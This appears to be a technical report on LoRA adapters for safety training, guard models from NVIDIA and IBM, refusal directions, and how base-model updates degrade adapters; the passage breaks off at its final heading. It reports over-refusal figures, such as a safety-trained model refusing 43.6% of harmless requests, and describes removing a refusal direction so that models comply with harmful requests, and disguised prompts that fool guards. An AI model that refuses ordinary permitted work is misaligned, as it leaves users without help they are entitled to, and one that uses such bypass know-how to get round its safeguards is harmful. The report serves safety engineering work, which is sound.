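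Full fine-tuning made the models safe but much worse at reasoning. With LoRA, the best 7-billion-parameter versions beat the original model on every reasoning test, and their safety scores were about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA lost a little reasoning ability and was about as safe as the fully fine-tuned version. LoRA also needed half as many GPUs as full fine-tuning.

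An adapter of rank 1 was enough. At this rank, the matrix A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the correction to a layer's output is

α(a·x)b

The product a·x is a single number that measures how strongly the input x matches the pattern in a. The adapter multiplies the fixed pattern b by this number and adds the result to the output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 trained numbers. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman raised the rank, reasoning scores on the larger model generally fell, though only slightly between ranks 1 and 8. Safety fell between ranks 4 and 64. They could shrink the adapter further by placing it on just one of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer. Restricting it to 16 of the 48 layers also worked well if those layers were in the middle of the model.

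The comparison probably makes LoRA look better than it is. Both methods used the same learning rate, which may have put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage because it usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA. The 7-billion-parameter results also come from the best of ten saved versions, and choosing a version by its test scores tends to inflate those scores.

A more serious gap is that Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test over-refusal. When Lee and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with DirectRefusal and LoRA, the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1.2% to 43.6%. On a related 8-billion-parameter model, average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.9%. Lee and colleagues used rank 32 and adapted different matrices, so the rank-1 variants may refuse harmless requests at a different rate. Anyone releasing a variant trained this way should first test it for over-refusal.

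### Results for ordinary chat models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, ran a fuller comparison on models that answer without long reasoning. They trained on about 4,000 disguised harmful requests with safe responses, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, which makes the comparison fairer. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak and accuracy on MATH-500 (mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). All the training here used only safety examples.

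| Model and training | Attack success rate | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 40.05% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 0.05% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| LoRA, supervised fine-tuning | 7.80% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| LoRA, DPO | 29.40% | 71.6% | 70.2% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 18.30% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 0.05% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| LoRA, supervised fine-tuning | 0.45% | 45.6% | 53.5% |
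| LoRA, DPO | 11.15% | 46.2% | 54.4% |
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 56.70% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 0.00% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| LoRA, supervised fine-tuning | 7.15% | 12.6% | 53.4% |
| LoRA, DPO | 40.00% | 11.8% | 55.1% |

On Qwen and Llama, supervised fine-tuning with LoRA produced slightly less safe models than full fine-tuning but kept nearly all of their general ability. Adding 12,000 general examples to the full fine-tuning data did not match LoRA's results. Qwen trained on this mixture had an attack success rate of 16.25% and a mathematics score of 61.4%.

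Other results are less favourable to LoRA. With DPO, most of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen and Mistral still worked after LoRA training, while full fine-tuning reduced Qwen's attack success rate much further, to 15.95%. Even with supervised fine-tuning, Mistral's general knowledge score fell by 3.4 points and its open-ended conversation score by about 5%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model needed a higher rank, 16, for the best result, and its mathematics score still dropped from 74.8% to 71.0%. Rank 1 may therefore be enough for only some models.

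The collapse of Llama and Mistral on MMLU also suggests that the safety tax is partly over-refusal. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 9% must often be failing to answer in the required form, and Mou and colleagues found on inspection that these models frequently refused harmless instructions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman similarly mention that their fully fine-tuned models often refused programming tasks. The models may therefore still have some of the ability they seem to have lost, although a user still gets no answer when a model refuses a mathematics question.

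Mou and colleagues did not run a dedicated over-refusal test. The scores on general tests show that their LoRA variants still answer ordinary questions, but those scores are weak evidence of how the variants respond to harmless questions that look suspicious.

### Adding patches as new attacks appear

New ways of disguising harmful requests keep appearing, so a safety variant needs updating. Mou and colleagues simulated this by dividing the 15 attack types in their training data into three groups and training on one group at a time, adding a LoRA patch in each round.

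On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 40.05% to 32.55% after the first round, 21.70% after the second and 14.55% after the third, while the mathematics score fell by only one point. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 18.30% to 1.50% and the conversation score fell by 3.6%. Three rounds of full fine-tuning with DPO left Llama's attack success rate at 8.65% and cut its general-knowledge score from 54.5% to 44.7%. That comparison changes the training method as well as the use of adapters, so the difference can't be attributed to LoRA alone.

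A single LoRA run on all 15 types of attack reduced the attack success rate on Qwen to 7.80%, about half the rate after three successive patches. If the old examples are still available, retraining one adapter on everything may be better than adding more patches, especially since a run is so cheap.

The base model stayed the same throughout, so these results support patching a fixed model against new attacks but do not show whether a patch would still work after the base model is updated. The attacks were also set in advance, whereas real attackers would study the patched model and look for attacks that still work.

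### Why such a small change might be enough

A language model represents each word fragment internally as a list of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across these numbers, largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

Researchers find the direction by averaging the activations for a set of harmful prompts, averaging those for harmless prompts, and subtracting one average from the other. They scale the result to length 1 and call it r. While the model is running, they can then replace its activations x in two ways:

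- x + cr, where c is a positive number, pushes the model towards refusal
- x − (x·r)r removes whatever part of x lies along r

Adding a single direction to a chat model's activations makes it refuse harmless instructions. When that direction was removed, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. If one direction controls refusal, safety training could need only a rank-1 adapter, which adds varying amounts of one pattern to a layer's output. Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer this explanation for why a rank-1 adapter was enough in their experiments. They contrast it with full fine-tuning, which changed most layers of their 14-billion-parameter model along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, many of them presumably unnecessary.

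*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime or declining an incomplete request. Many of the directions were clearly different, but pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

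This may explain why crude safety training so easily causes over-refusal. An adapter can in principle do better than a constant correction, because the size of its correction depends on the input. But it has to learn which inputs call for refusal, and a dataset containing only harmful requests provides little training signal for distinguishing them from harmless ones.

Models may already make much of that distinction internally. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. Under some disguised attacks, a model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it. If so, safety training mainly has to connect that recognition to a refusal, which would help explain why a few hundred examples and a tiny adapter can achieve so much. It would also explain why Lee and colleagues' method works, and why they warn that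 it may fail on a model that has only been pretrained.

### Whether adapters really leave other abilities alone

Mou and colleagues propose that a LoRA safety update does little damage to general performance because it responds to different input directions from those the original weights mainly use. Low rank explains why the adapter can be small, but not why the damage is limited. They ranked the input directions of each weight matrix by how strongly the matrix responds to them, did the same for the update, and compared the top eight of each on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Even in the matrices with the most overlap, LoRA typically scored below 0.1, while full fine-tuning generally scored above 0.4. LoRA adapters for finance and programming overlapped more than the safety adapter and harmed general performance more.

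The mathematical argument is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out interference only if the update is perpendicular to every input direction the original matrix responds to. A large weight matrix normally responds to all of them to some extent, so no update can avoid them all, and Mou and colleagues measured only the strongest few. Their measurements of activations are more convincing. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA changed the activations less for harmless prompts and more for disguised attacks, as a safety update should.

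Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA produced less overlap, but the difference was sometimes small, and it was reversed for a few types of matrix. They then tried to reduce the overlap further, which is a better test of whether overlap causes the damage. Adjusting the finished adapter modestly improved the balance of safety and reasoning on some tests and made it slightly worse on one programming test. Low overlap probably helps, but it does not seem to be the main reason for LoRA's results.

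In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) calculated how safety training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models and identified the main directions of that change. Later training on harmful data did not use these directions more than training on mathematics did, as it should have if they belonged to safety alone. Keeping only the part of an update that lay along these directions made mathematics training more effective and harmful training more harmful, compared with keeping an equal share along random directions. Any change along these directions appears to have a large effect. This is compatible with the success of small adapters, but it is evidence against the idea that safety occupies a separate part of the model.

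The training answers may matter as much as the size of the update. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss of reasoning ability after safety training to examples written in a style unlike the model's own. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples to suit the model raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with training on the originals. Reasoning declined more when the examples were further from the model's usual output.

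Lee and colleagues found the same problem with LoRA. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points. When they trained Qwen3-4B on its own refusals with the reasoning deleted, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 77.2% when they left the reasoning in. LoRA alone therefore does not prevent the safety tax, because an adapter trained on unsuitable answers can greatly reduce reasoning accuracy.

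Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes during training, so it doesn't need answers from another source. *SAVeR$^2$* uses this approach after a short round of supervised training and selecting moderately difficult prompts. Reinforcement learning tends to take longer, however. For Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues needed 21.3 hours for a standard version and about 3 hours for their own method. The standard version preserved slightly more reasoning ability (45.7% against 44.0%) but left the model less safe.

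### Safety variants available to download

Lee and colleagues used LoRA to train variants of several sizes of Qwen3 and of DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's answers. The variants differ greatly in quality.

| Base model | Harmful answers on HarmBench, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Average reasoning accuracy, before and after |
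|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.3% → 53.0% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.8% → 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% → 40.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

The smallest DeepSeek variant still gives harmful answers to more than half of the HarmBench requests, so a school or company can't assume a model is safe because its description says "safety-trained". The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was safer after training on STAR-1, with 21.3% harmful answers, but it refused 12.0% of harmless requests and lost about three points of reasoning accuracy.

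Kim and colleagues (2026) released another family of models, R1-Alt, in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*. They argue that reasoning models give harmful answers because of how their reasoning is organised, and they used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples to change it. Bianchi and colleagues also released their older models, which they trained with LoRA. Huang and colleagues used full fine-tuning and published their code and both safety datasets, so others can reproduce their variants. Full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model with DirectRefusal took 10 minutes, but it required eight high-end GPUs and 414 gigabytes of memory.

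## Guard models released as adapters

An adapter can also turn a chat model into a guard model, which labels conversations instead of taking part in them. NVIDIA and IBM both publish such models. How much maintenance a guard needs depends largely on whether it runs on its own copy of a base model or shares the chat model's weights.

### From language model to content filter

The input to a guard model is one long text that contains an instruction to check a conversation, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the required format for the verdict. The developer trains the model by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on thousands of these texts, each followed by the correct verdict.

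The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025) includes an example in Hindi in which a user asks for help getting an AK-47 for self-defence. The chat model declines and suggests pepper spray, a personal alarm or self-defence classes. The guard receives this exchange with a list of 23 categories and returns three fields.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User safety | unsafe |
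| Response safety | safe |
| Safety categories | guns and illegal weapons |

With separate labels for the two messages, the operator can let the chat model's refusal through and still record the request.

Because the categories are part of the input, an operator can add one without retraining. IBM's Granite Guardian, a separate guard model, accepts a criterion written in plain English. In IBM's example, the criterion is that the message contains personal information, and the guard answers "yes" when the user offers a social security number. IBM warns that custom criteria need testing, and Llama Guard's poor results with Bluesky's content policy, described earlier, suggest the same.

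A guard can also produce a score. The program running it can read the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe", or the developer can add a classification head, a small output layer that calculates the score directly. Alderete and colleagues found that the choice between a head and a written verdict made little difference to accuracy. The operator blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Changing the threshold helps little if the guard often scores harmless messages above harmful ones. On some unfamiliar test sets, the small classifiers with a head ranked prompts less accurately than an 8-billion-parameter model that was given only written instructions.

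### NVIDIA's guards for Llama-3.1-8B

NVIDIA has used LoRA for its guard models since 2024. *AEGIS* (2024) describes training rank-16 adapters for Llama Guard, which Meta had made from Llama-2-7B. The training used 11,000 examples and one machine with eight GPUs. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), this work produced two versions, Defensive and Permissive.

Two later guards use the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their base. NVIDIA first called the older one Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety and now calls it Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2.

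| | V2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 16 | 8 |
| Adapted matrices | All attention and feed-forward matrices, and the output layer | Query and value matrices only |
| Trained parameters (calculated) | About 44 million | About 3.4 million |
| Main training data | Human prompts with model-written responses | V2's English data, translations of it, and new synthetic examples |

For V2, NVIDIA used about 25,000 prompts and conversations, 5,000 synthetic refusals, and about 8,000 examples of keeping a chatbot on a set topic. Mistral-7B wrote the responses. People labelled the content, and three larger language models labelled the responses. The labelling project took six months, with an average of twelve annotators at a time. If they worked full-time, they did six person-years of work, which would have cost far more than training the adapter.

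Alderete and colleagues trained their classifiers on the public version of this dataset, so the faults they found also matter to anyone reusing it. Besides the duplicates and missing prompts mentioned earlier, the refusal file repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts from the rest of the training data. This raises the unsafe share of the training data to 59.1%, compared with 52.8% in the cleaned test set, and may partly explain why their classifiers flagged so many harmless prompts. NVIDIA's own guard may have the same tendency, which an organisation could test for with harmless prompts that look suspicious.

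NVIDIA trained version 3 between February and July 2025 and released it on 28 October. It supports English, Spanish, Mandarin, German, French, Hindi, Japanese, Arabic and Thai, and NVIDIA reports that it also works well in others, for a total of more than 20. Mixtral models generated the synthetic examples, a large Qwen model labelled them, and people curated none of the new data.

Version 3's reported scores vary widely: 96.8 on Aya Red-teaming, 95.4 on MultiJail, 91.5 on RTP-LX, 85.3 on NVIDIA's own test set, 76.1 on PolyGuardPrompts and 67.0 on XSafety. NVIDIA does not name the metric, so the scores may not be plain accuracy. They also don't show how often the guard blocks harmless messages. In its card for Version 2, NVIDIA lists seven test sets without scores and warns that a disguised prompt can trick the guard into labelling harmful content as safe.

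In version 3, NVIDIA went against the usual advice to adapt every matrix, but it also changed the data, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller adapter reduced accuracy, if at all. The scores suggest that 3.4 million trained parameters can be enough for a useful multilingual filter.

### One model for both jobs

Running an 8-billion-parameter guard beside an 8-billion-parameter chat model roughly doubles the memory needed. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, wanted to run both on devices such as phones, so they designed a guard that uses the chat model's own weights. The system processes a text x in one of two ways:

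- to chat: h_chat(f(φ(x)))
- to guard: h_guard(f′(φ(x)))

Here φ turns the text into lists of numbers, f is the chat model's stack of layers, and f′ is the same stack with a LoRA adapter switched on. The output layer h_chat predicts the next word, while h_guard gives one score for overall harm and one for each of 14 categories. The developer must keep the adapter separate, because merging it would change the chat model too.

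The Samsung team trained rank-32 adapters for the query and key matrices of the attention mechanism in three Llama chat models. It used training data from BeaverTails-30k, a collection of prompts and responses that crowdworkers labelled. These are the results on the BeaverTails-30k test set.

| Guard | Extra parameters | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama-3.2-1B | 3 million | 85% | 16% |
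| LoRA-Guard on Llama-3.1-8B | 10 million | 88% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 1 billion | 49% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 8 billion | 52% | 3% |

The comparison favours LoRA-Guard because it was trained on the same collection and Meta's guards were not. A fairer comparison is with a version of Llama Guard 2 fully fine-tuned on BeaverTails. That version scored 0.85 on F1, which combines the share of harmful text caught with the share of warnings that are correct, and flagged 10% of harmless exchanges. LoRA-Guard on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 and flagged 15%, so it performed about as well while adding roughly a thousandth as many parameters.

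A 15% false-alarm rate would still be a serious problem in everyday use. If 100 messages in 10,000 are harmful and the test rates hold, LoRA-Guard catches 88 of them and wrongly flags 1,485 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 catches 52 and wrongly flags 297.

LoRA-Guard also did worse on unfamiliar data. On a test set from OpenAI, it ranked messages almost as well as Llama Guard 3 but raised considerably more false alarms. Elesedy and colleagues think this is because BeaverTails labels rather mild content as unsafe, and they suggest training on a custom dataset. On ToxicChat, which contains conversations from a public chatbot demonstration, every guard they tried did poorly. Scores for the category labels were high for privacy violations but low for misinformation and terrorism, so an operator should be careful about applying different rules to different categories.

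### IBM's Guardian adapters

IBM offers a newer version of the shared design. IBM's *Granite Guardian Library*, the card for the repository granitelib-guardian-r1.0, lists four LoRA adapters:

- Guardian Core detects harmful content, attempts to get round safety rules, profanity, social bias and similar risks, as well as some factual errors and faulty uses of software tools.
- Policy Guardrails checks a situation against a written policy and answers that it complies, violates the policy or is ambiguous.
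- Factuality Detection looks for conflicts between an answer and a set of source documents.
- Factuality Correction rewrites an answer to remove such conflicts.

Only Guardian Core and Policy Guardrails are content filters in the usual sense. In IBM's documentation for *Granite Switch*, a tool that combines adapters with a base model, the sample sentence "Group X people are all lazy" receives a social-bias score of 0.964. IBM's sample code for a similar check treats a score of 0.5 or more as a detected risk.

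IBM has also made shared guards faster. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. An ordinary adapter changes those results, so the model must process the conversation again when the guard takes over. IBM's "activated" adapters switch on only after a special marker in the text, and reuse the results the base model has stored. This reuse probably makes them depend even more closely on their base model.

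IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* reports results for a related adapter that checks whether an answer meets a list of requirements. On this task, where guessing would score 50%, the 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 scored 51% with instructions alone and 84% with the adapter. This is encouraging for guards, but checking requirements is a different task from recognising harm.

The library works with only some Granite models. IBM first released it for one small model, Granite 4.0 Micro (*What's New in Mellea 0.4.0 + Granite Libraries Release*). IBM's *granite switch 4.1 8b preview*, released on 5 May 2026, has all four Guardian adapters built into the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1. IBM offers similar previews with 3 and 30 billion parameters. IBM Research says the libraries are available for all Granite 4.1 models.

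### When the chat model changes

A separate guard and a chat model exchange only text, so an organisation can replace the chat model and keep the same guard. *Granite Guardian* (2025) presents IBM's separate guard as usable with any language model. A guard can also be built on an older base model. In October 2025, NVIDIA released version 3 of its guard for a Llama model that Meta had published in July 2024. Version 2 uses the same base, so a user can move to version 3 by replacing the adapter and updating the prompt.

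A guard that shares the chat model's weights needs a new adapter when those weights change, because an adapter fits only the base model it was trained on. IBM's *Granite Core Library*, the model card for a related set of adapters, lists a separate version of each adapter for Granite 4.0 Micro and for each of three sizes of Granite 4.1.

New adapters may also arrive later than the new model. When IBM released Granite 3.3, it published a set of adapters for the previous version, 3.2, and was still gathering feedback before developing any for 3.3, according to Soule and Bergmann in *IBM Granite 3.3*. Those adapters helped with document search, but a guard adapter could be delayed too. An organisation that relied on it would have to postpone the update, run without the filter, or keep the old model loaded as a separate guard.

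When a chatbot moves to a new model, keeping the old model for the guard is often the best option, because the guard and the chatbot do not have to share a copy. For example, a company whose chatbot runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could use one copy of that model for both the chatbot and NVIDIA's adapter. If it later changed the chatbot's model, it could keep the old copy for the guard. It would lose the memory saving, about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but it would not have to retrain the guard.

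Even a separate guard may need retesting when the chat model changes. Mistral-7B wrote the responses in V2's training data, and Alpaca, another 7-billion-parameter model, wrote those in BeaverTails. A newer chat model may write longer answers, show its reasoning, or phrase harmful advice in ways absent from the guard's training data. None of these developers measured the effect of changing the chat model, but the weak results on unfamiliar data are a reason to expect some loss of accuracy. The risk is probably greater for responses than for prompts, since users may keep asking similar questions. A sensible test would send a fixed set of prompts to the new chat model, have the guard label the answers, and have people check a sample of both the blocked and the accepted ones.

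### Leaving the filter out

The operator of an open-weight model decides whether to use a guard. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* explains that in NeMo Guardrails, the company's software for adding checks to chat systems, an operator turns on Llama Guard by adding it to a configuration file. The operator can turn it off just as easily by deleting the entry.

A guard adapter shares the chat model's weights, but training the adapter does not make the chat model refuse more requests. In IBM's preview model, a request that doesn't name an adapter goes to the base model as usual. Switching off LoRA-Guard's adapter restores exactly the original chat model. Elesedy and colleagues present this as an advantage because the guard cannot harm the quality of the chat. It also means that without the filter, users have only the protection that the developer built into the model.

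IBM signs its adapter files so that users can check that nobody has altered them. This protects operators who want the genuine filter, but doesn't prevent others from running the model without it.

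## Why a base-model update breaks an adapter, and what retraining costs

An adapter consists of corrections to one particular set of weights, so a new version of the base model can make it useless. How badly it fails depends on what the developer changed. A refresh changes only the weights, while a generation change also alters the layers, their shapes or the vocabulary.

Software usually can't attach the old adapter after a generation change, whereas after a refresh the adapter loads normally but may work badly. A refresh can be riskier for a safety variant, because the model still runs and people may not notice that it now refuses less often.

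### What changes between versions

The Heirloom experiments by Chen and colleagues include both kinds of update. This table shows what changed in the Qwen updates they used.

| Update | Kind | Layers | Layers with ordinary attention | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Refresh | 36 (no change) | 36 (no change) | 151,936 (no change) |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Generation change | 36 → 32 | 36 → 8 | 151,936 → 248,320 |
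| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Generation change | 28 → 24 | 28 → 6 | 151,936 → 248,320 |

Each correction BA must have the same dimensions as the matrix W it is added to. The safety adapter that Lee and colleagues trained for Qwen3-4B corrects the query and value matrices in 36 layers. Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers, and only eight of them use ordinary attention. The other 24 use linear attention, which relates words to earlier ones with less computation and has different matrices. Most of the adapter's corrections therefore have no matching matrix in the new model.

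Qwen3.5 also has a larger vocabulary, which is the numbered list of word fragments that a model can read and write. It numbers the fragments differently from Qwen3 and may divide the same sentence in different places. Some adapters, such as NVIDIA's V2 guard, also correct the output layer, which has one row for every fragment. An adapter of that kind made for Qwen3 would have 151,936 rows, so it would not fit the output layer of Qwen3.5, which has 248,320.

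Some matrices keep the same shape from one model generation to the next, so a developer might hope to reuse part of the adapter. Chen and colleagues tried this with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini, which have the same width and number of layers. Phi-4-mini, however, has six times the vocabulary and organises attention differently. The adapters had learned which of 15 tags a particular person would give a film. The researchers copied the parts that still fitted, those for the attention output and feed-forward matrices.

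The copied parts changed only 107 of the new model's 2,555 answers and raised its accuracy by 0.3 points. They were not a useful starting point for retraining either, since accuracy ended 4.5 points lower than when training started from a general film-tagging adapter made for the new model.

### Why an adapter that loads can still misfire

In a refresh every matrix keeps its shape, so the old adapter still fits and still adds (α/r)BAx to a layer's output. But x, the layer's input activations, comes from earlier layers whose weights have changed. Training fitted A to patterns in the old activations. The same sentence now produces different activations, and A may respond to them weakly or to the wrong patterns.

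B has a similar problem. It adds patterns that later layers of the old model turned into a refusal, and those layers have changed too. The update also changes the base model's behaviour. If the new version already refuses a certain kind of request, the old correction may make it refuse harmless requests that look similar.

The weakening is easy to calculate for a rank-1 adapter, as in this example with invented numbers. The adapter's correction is α(a·x)b, where α is 1 and a has length 1. Suppose the old model represents harmful requests along exactly the direction a, and refuses when the correction is 7 or more. A request with strength 10 in that direction gives a·x = 10, so the model refuses.

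Now suppose a refresh turns the direction that marks harmful requests by 60 degrees, while a stays where it was. The same request gives

a·x = 10 × cos 60° = 5

The correction is now half its former size, and the model answers. A 30-degree turn would have left 87% of the correction, and a 90-degree turn none.

| Request | Strength | Correction before refresh | Correction after refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
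| Plainly harmful | 20 | 20 (refuses) | 10 (refuses) |
| Harmful but disguised | 10 | 10 (refuses) | 5 (answers) |
| Harmless, about household chemicals | 10 | 0 (answers) | 7.1 (refuses) |

The last row assumes that the model represents household chemicals along another direction, and that the refresh moved this direction from 90 to 45 degrees away from a. In this example, the variant has become both less safe and more prone to over-refusal. A tester who tried only plainly harmful requests would notice neither problem.

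Higher-rank adapters respond to several directions, and a base-model update could rotate each one by a different amount. This makes the size of the loss hard to predict from the weights alone, so the practical way to measure it is to test the adapter on the updated model.

### What happened when researchers copied adapters

Chen and colleagues measured how a base-model update affected film-tagging adapters for 19 people, each of whom had tagged between 92 and 251 films. They trained each person's adapter on three-quarters of that person's films and tested it on the rest, rotating the films so that each was in the test set once. Then they moved the adapters from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

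| Version | Accuracy | Previously correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Old model with personal adapter | 58.9% | |
| New model with copied adapter | 51.6% | 23% |
| New model with retrained adapter | 58.3% | 17% |
| New model with general film-tagging adapter | 44.5% | 37% |

Copying the adapter lowered accuracy by 7.2 points (calculated before rounding), and results were worse for 18 of the 19 people. The copied adapter still did better than the general one, which was not trained on the individual's data, and kept roughly half of the gain from personal training. Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. Accuracy ended one point lower when retraining started from the copied weights than when it started from the general adapter.

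Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Science and Technology of China reported a similar partial loss in *ReLoRA*. They trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. They then continued pretraining the base model on biomedical papers, shopping reviews, computer science papers and news articles in turn, and attached the same adapter after each stage.

The adapter did worse on all four updated models than on the original, but using it was always better than using no adapter. The loss did not simply grow with the amount of new training, since the final model had the most new training and worked best of the four with the old adapter. The researchers suggest this is because news resembles the original pretraining text more than the other material does. If so, knowing whether a developer calls an update large or small is little help in predicting whether an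 adapter will still work.

In another experiment, the researchers further trained the model on OpenOrca, a dataset of instructions and answers. They describe direct copying as adding the update and the old adapter together at full strength. This scored 52.4% on MMLU and 35.6% on a test that involves sorting messages into 20 topics. New adapters trained from scratch for the updated model scored 81.4% and 76.2% on the same tests. When the researchers searched for a better starting point for retraining, they consistently multiplied the old adapter's strength by 1.4 to 1.9. That is what one would expect if the adapter's corrections had become too weak, but it doesn't prove that their directions had changed.

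Neither group tested refusals. A safety adapter might lose less than these adapters did, because an aligned base model already refuses harmful requests without one, whereas it has no information about an individual user's taste in films. A safety adapter might also lose more on disguised attacks, which often succeed by a narrow margin. Xu and colleagues simulated their base-model updates with LoRA because they lacked the hardware to change every weight, and a developer's real update may alter a model more. The results are good evidence that copying an adapter can do damage, but only weakly indicate how much it would damage refusals.

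### How an unchanged average can hide new failures

The last column in the table of film-tagging results gives the negative flip rate. It is the share of items that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong:

negative flip rate = items right before and wrong after ÷ items right before

A retrained adapter can get many questions wrong that the old one answered correctly, even when overall accuracy hardly changes. After the refresh, the retrained adapters were only about half a point less accurate, but 17% of the previously correct answers became wrong. In every 100 answers, about ten went from right to wrong and about nine from wrong to right. When Chen and colleagues moved from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B and retrained, average accuracy rose from 54.3% to 56.7%, but 21% of the previously correct answers still became wrong.

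For a safety variant, the equivalent is the share of harmful requests that the old version refused and the new version answers. Here is an invented test with 1,000 harmful requests.

| | New version refuses | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refused (950) | 910 | 40 |
| Old version answered (50) | 40 | 10 |

Both versions answer 50 harmful requests, so harmful compliance is 5% before and after the update. But 40 of the updated version's 50 failures are new, which the 5% figure doesn't show. The negative flip rate is 40 ÷ 950, or 4.2%. If the old failures were mostly requests for pirated films and the new ones concern self-harm, a school would have good reason to reject the update. An operator may also have built filters for the 50 failures it knew about, and these would not catch the new ones.

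Some flips are due to chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated a retraining with the same settings, the two results for one person's test films differed by two to three points on average. A developer can allow for this by training the adapter twice on the old base and measuring the flip rate between the two runs. Only a rate clearly above that one is evidence against the update. The film-tagging rates are probably also higher than a good safety variant would have, since many films fit several tags and even the best adapters were wrong about 40% of the time.

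Comparing versions item by item requires a record of the old answers. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises app developers to save what their prompts produce before the model changes, because the older model is hard to obtain afterward. Users of an open-weight model can keep the old files and rerun them, but it is still worth saving the answers with the judge model's labels, because a later change of judge would otherwise look like a change in the model.

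### Apple's adapters for app developers

Apple's adapter toolkit shows how frequent updates affect people who build adapters. In 2025, Apple gave app developers the toolkit to train LoRA adapters for the language model built into its devices. These adapters were for apps, not safety variants, although Apple's listed reasons for training one included the need to follow "a specific style, format, or policy".

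Each version of the toolkit contained the files for one version of the model. Developers who wanted to support people on different system versions had to train a separate adapter with each version of the toolkit. An adapter took up about 160 megabytes, so Apple told developers to keep the adapters on a server and have each device download the one that matched its model. Apple also warned in the guide that adapters have "steep requirements to train (and re-train for OS updates)" and recommended trying better prompts first.

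Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists a new on-device model with version 26.4 of its operating systems in February 2026 and another with version 27, announced in June. Both times, Apple told developers to retest their prompts because the model changes when users update their devices. The February release also adjusted Apple's own safety filters to block harmless content less often. An app's refusals could therefore change even if its developer did nothing.

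Apple described the model in version 27 as "rebuilt from the ground up". A developer had already asked for a matching toolkit in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, and the reply was that Apple no longer supported adapters as of version 27. In another thread, scwl's *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer called the toolkit deprecated and suggested a different framework, Core AI. The last toolkit, 26.0.0, does not work with version 27 or later, so developers cannot retrain their adapters for the new model.

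Neither reply includes a reason or shows that Apple found adapters unworkable. Apple still uses its own adapters for some photo-editing features in its 2026 image model. A company that controls both the base model and the adapters can update them together, but an outside developer has to follow the platform's schedule and can lose access altogether.

Apple lets apps run other language models through the same programming framework, so a developer could supply an open-weight model with its own adapter and decide when to update both. However, users would have to download a whole model with the app.

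### The recurring cost of keeping a variant current

An organisation that follows every update pays for each variant again each time:

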